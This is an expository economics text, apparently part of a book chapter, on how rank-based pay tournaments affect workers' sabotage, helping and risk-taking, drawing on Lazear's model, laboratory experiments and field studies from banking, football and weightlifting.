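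An employer can also make ratings more accurate without requiring a fixed distribution. In 2003 a German retail bank gave the managers of 23 branches each employee's sales figures, while managers in more than 250 other branches continued to divide the bonus pool based on their impressions. Kampkötter and Sliwka report that profits rose by about 2% on average and 5% in the largest branches, at no cost to the bank. Profits did not rise in small branches, presumably because their managers already knew which employees sold well.

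### When a worker can hold others back

In another version of their experiment, Berger and colleagues let workers anonymously block a colleague's screen for 20 seconds, though workers who did so lost three seconds themselves. In this version, groups under the forced distribution produced less than groups that were not under it.

Edward Lazear had explained why in 1989, when he added sabotage to the tournament model. A worker wins if her output is higher than her rival's, so lowering the rival's output by one unit helps her exactly as much as raising her own. Let s be the amount of sabotage and K(s) its cost to the saboteur, including the risk of getting caught. In a symmetric equilibrium between two workers,

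C′(e) = K′(s) = (W1 − W2) g(0)

A larger prize spread therefore raises both effort and sabotage. How much the employer gains depends on whether workers find it easier to work harder or to sabotage each other.

In the earlier example, where effort costs e²/2 and a unit of output is worth 1, a spread of 3.54 produced an effort of 1 and left each worker with 0.50. If workers can also sabotage each other, at a cost of 2s² for an amount s, the same spread leads each to choose an effort of 1 and sabotage of 0.25. Output falls to 0.75 each, and only 0.125 is left after both costs. If the firm cuts the spread to 2.13, effort falls to 0.6 and sabotage to 0.15, but each worker is left with 0.225. The best spread is smaller than before because a larger spread now increases sabotage as well as effort.

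Output still rises with the spread in this example, because harming a colleague is harder than working. If harming were easier than working, unequal pay could lead each worker to destroy more than she produces, and the firm would do better with equal pay. Lazear thought this could explain why firms narrow pay differences among people who work closely together. The theory doesn't require them to care about fairness, though they may.

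### Why large groups are safer

Harming one rival helps a contestant less when there are many rivals, because it also improves the others' chances. Since the prizes are fixed, if producing one more unit raises a contestant's expected winnings, her rivals' combined expected winnings fall by the same amount. With n identical contestants and one prize, each rival loses that amount divided by n − 1. Lowering one rival's output by one unit would gain her that same smaller amount.

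The table gives both gains for normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a prize worth 1.

| Contestants | Raising own output by one unit | Lowering one rival's by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 0.282 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.0003 |

One argument for letting outsiders apply for a promotion is that it gives colleagues less reason to harm each other. If an equally good outsider joins two colleagues competing for a job, each colleague has as much reason to work as before but only half as much reason to harm the other. Neither can easily harm the outsider. This result comes from the model, not from an experiment, and it depends on the outsider being about as good as the colleagues. A much stronger outsider would discourage both of them.

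The same arithmetic is a reason to rank people across a whole department. When a manager has to rank just three people in one office, each of them has a strong reason to want the others to do badly.

Large groups protect against attacks on individual rivals better than against secrecy. An employee who hides a useful document from the whole office sets back every rival at once. However large the group, this improves her chance of winning as much as an equal rise in her own output would.

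### Sabotage in the laboratory

Most of the direct evidence on sabotage comes from laboratories, because people who sabotage colleagues try to hide it. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) ran sessions with 336 students. In the main versions, one student acted as employer and three as workers, and each group stayed together for 30 rounds. The employer chose a total wage bill of either 300 or 600 tokens and a pay gap of 0 to 192 tokens between one winner and two losers. Each worker then chose a level of effort and a level of sabotage. Each unit of sabotage lowered both rivals' output by one.

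Effort and sabotage both rose with the spread, as Lazear predicted, but by less than half as much as the model implies. Compared with equal pay, the largest spread raised effort by about 21 units per worker and sabotage by about 8. Because each worker had two rivals, sabotage offset about 16 of the 21 units. The remaining gain was not statistically significant.

In the basic version, workers under unequal pay chose an average effort of 38 and sabotage of 11, compared with 25 and 6 under equal pay. At these averages, the extra effort and sabotage cost each worker about 16 tokens, while the extra output was worth only about 7 tokens to the employer. The contest was therefore probably wasteful overall, even though it looks mildly productive from the employer's side. The comparison is rough, because employers chose the contracts themselves and may have picked unequal pay in groups that were already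 doing badly.

Some participants sabotaged others even under equal pay, which is odd because it cost them money and could win them nothing. Groups stayed together for the whole session, so some of the sabotage may have been revenge for earlier rounds.

Harbring and Irlenbusch also tested three ways of reducing the damage. The first was to pay more. When the wage bill was higher, workers put in about nine more units of effort at any given spread and didn't increase their sabotage. This looks like gratitude, but the employer paid 90 tokens more for extra output worth about 71.

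Describing the task in plain language also reduced sabotage. Average sabotage was 9.5 in groups whose instructions mentioned only choosing numbers "A" and "B", and 7.1 in groups whose instructions mentioned employers, employees and "sabotage". A code of conduct might work in a similar way, although most employees presumably already know that wrecking a colleague's work is wrong.

Letting all four members of a group exchange messages had the largest effect. Average sabotage fell to 4.4 and output per worker more than doubled, from 15.4 to 34.7. Employers used the messages to agree on high equal wages in return for hard work, and chose equal pay in 60% of rounds instead of 29%. Messaging therefore worked largely by replacing the tournament with equal pay. It also depended on the group having more rounds to play together, since the benefits for effort and sabotage had disappeared by the last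 round.

In an office, it is often easier to unfairly criticize a colleague's work than to damage it. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) paid people to stuff envelopes and in some sessions let them judge each other's output. A tournament produced more effort than a piece rate only when workers could not judge each other. When they could, they marked each other down more in the tournament than under the piece rate. Workers expected this and made less effort from the start.

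The problem comes as much from who does the judging as from the prizes, so the easiest remedy is to stop rivals from judging each other. Firms that collect reviews from colleagues and then rank those same colleagues for bonuses recreate the conditions of the envelope experiment.

### Will people still help each other?

Outright sabotage is probably rare in most workplaces, but withholding help is easier, harder to detect and not against any rule. In the model the two have nearly the same effect, because a worker who helps a rival produce one more unit loses as much as she would have gained by destroying one of the rival's.

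Loberg and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 20 teams, in which a supervisor divided a bonus among three workers after each of ten rounds. Some supervisors had to follow a forced distribution, giving two-thirds to one worker, one-third to another and nothing to the last. The others could divide the money as they liked and mostly kept the shares close to equal.

| Task | Free division | Forced distribution |
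|---|---|---|
| Sorting cards alone, time taken | 314 seconds | 274 seconds |
| Sorting cards as a team, time taken | 395 seconds | 472 seconds |
| Answering questions with shared clues, average error | 8.1% | 20.6% |

People working alone were 13% faster under the forced distribution, but teams doing almost the same task were 19% slower. In the third experiment, each worker held one clue that the others lacked, and they could share clues in a chatroom that the supervisor couldn't see. Workers under the forced distribution wrote 41 words per round instead of 63 and made 5.2 useful statements instead of 8.2. Their small talk did not change significantly, so they seem to have specifically held back information.

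Unfairness, as well as rivalry, may partly explain the result for teams. The supervisor knew how long the team had taken but had no measure of each member's contribution, and still had to give one of them nothing. Workers in the two cooperative tasks rated the forced distribution as clearly less fair, while those who worked alone showed no significant difference. The rule might do less harm in firms whose managers can tell who did what. Managers often can't tell in creative work, where the rule may not even bring the usual gain in effort. Cardinaels and Feichter (2021), in *Forced Rating Systems from Employee and Supervisor Perspectives*, found no difference in effort or performance on a creative task between forced and free ratings by supervisors.

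Evidence from real workplaces is weaker but broadly similar. In *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, Drago and Garvey (1998) used a survey that asked employees in Australian work groups how willing their colleagues were to help. Where promotion offered strong incentives, people helped less and put more effort into their own work. Asking about colleagues was sensible because few people admit to being unhelpful. However, workplaces with strong promotion incentives may also differ in other ways that affect helping and effort.

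Helping also takes time, which matters even to someone who isn't competing. Brown and Heywood (2009), in *Helpless in finance*, surveyed finance employees who were on individual performance pay. Those who said they did not help their co-workers earned significantly more, and so did those who said their co-workers helped them. Employees seem to have earned the most when they received help without giving it.

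In the German workplace survey, by contrast, employees of firms with a recommended distribution reported slightly more helping than employees elsewhere, and thought their pay fairer. Kampkötter and Sliwka suspect that these firms are just better managed, and the differences shrank when they took other good management practices into account. Reciprocal helping may also survive a guideline that managers can ignore. The survey is a reason not to assume that any ranking will damage relations between colleagues, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a strict curve.

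Employers usually try to restore cooperation by paying people partly for what the team produces. The bonus needed depends on how many people are competing. If each extra unit a worker produces raises her expected winnings by 20 cents, then with ten contestants and one prize, helping a colleague produce an extra unit costs her about 2 cents. A team bonus of about 22 cents a unit, shared equally among the ten, would make up for that. In a contest between two, the same help costs her 20 cents, and the bonus would have to be 40 cents a unit.

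Drago and Garvey found that profit-sharing had little effect on helping, perhaps because one employee's share of a whole company's profit is tiny. Rewards for very small teams look more promising. Loberg and colleagues mention a 2003 experiment in which pairs who earned a joint reward shared more information and trusted each other more than pairs who competed.

### Gambling from behind, playing safe in front

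Effort, sabotage and help all change a contestant's expected lead. She can also change how much luck affects her result, by choosing an untested method or a speculative project over a safer one. A contestant who is behind wants luck to matter more, because she will lose if nothing unusual happens, while one who is ahead wants it to matter less.

In a contest between two people whose luck has a standard deviation of 1, someone who expects to finish one unit behind wins 24% of the time. If she switches to a method that is no better on average but has twice the standard deviation, she wins 33% of the time. If she keeps her original method, her rival can protect his lead by halving the standard deviation of his own luck, which raises his chance of winning from 76% to 81%.

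Under Welch's curve, the temptation to take risks depends on where a worker stands. The next table shows what happens when one worker in a large department doubles the standard deviation of her luck from ten points to twenty. It assumes that her colleagues are all equally able and that their luck has a standard deviation of ten points.

| Her expected score | Top 20%, ordinary luck | Top 20%, doubled luck | Bottom 10%, ordinary luck | Bottom 10%, doubled luck |
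|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points below average | 1% | 12% | 59% | 54% |
| Average | 20% | 34% | 10% | 26% |
| 15 points above average | 74% | 63% | 0.3% | 8% |

The gamble raises the weak worker's chance of a bonus and lowers the risk of a bottom rating, while the strong worker sees the opposite effect. The average worker improves her chance of a bonus but more than doubles her risk of a bottom rating, so the threat of dismissal should keep her cautious. If the only prize is a promotion, she has no reason to avoid the gamble.

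Contestants can also take more risk and work less. In the basic example, doubling the effect of luck on results halves effort. If two equal contestants both switched to methods that were risky enough to do this, each would save 0.375 in effort costs and still win half the time. Workers who can see how risky each other's methods are therefore have a common interest in making the result depend more on luck, which leaves their employer with less effort.

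Football offers an unusually clear test of the incentive to attack or defend. In the 1990s leagues began to award three points for a win instead of two, with one point for a draw as before. Suppose a team that is level late in a match can gamble on an all-out attack that is equally likely to win or lose the game. The gamble was worth one point on average under the old rule, the same as a draw, but is worth one and a half under the new rule. A team that is one goal ahead now loses two points instead of one if it concedes an equalizer, so it has more reason to defend.

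Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied the change in 2006. According to Harbring and Irlenbusch, the pair compared league matches with matches that the same teams played in a competition whose rewards had not changed, which rules out most other explanations. Teams fielded more forwards and took more shots, but they also used more defenders and collected more yellow cards. Teams that were ahead became more cautious. The number of goals didn't rise, although the reform was meant to increase it.

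Weightlifting shows how people behave when they are behind. Lifters must announce the weight before each attempt, so researchers can see how much risk they meant to take, whether or not the lift succeeds. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero reported in 2012 that lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk. The leaders were more careful, as the theory predicts and as the better chicken growers were. But lifters far behind were also more careful. A lifter with no realistic hope of a medal may prefer a respectable total to a risky attempt.

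The simplest way for an employer to discourage gambling is to pay staff by their distance from the group's average instead of by rank. A gamble that is as likely to add ten units as to subtract ten then leaves expected pay unchanged. Smaller pay gaps between ranks also discourage gambling, and they reduce sabotage. A drug company choosing research projects might want to encourage gambling, because a failed project costs it little compared with what a success would bring. It would do better to keep the large prize and protect the jobs of those at the bottom.
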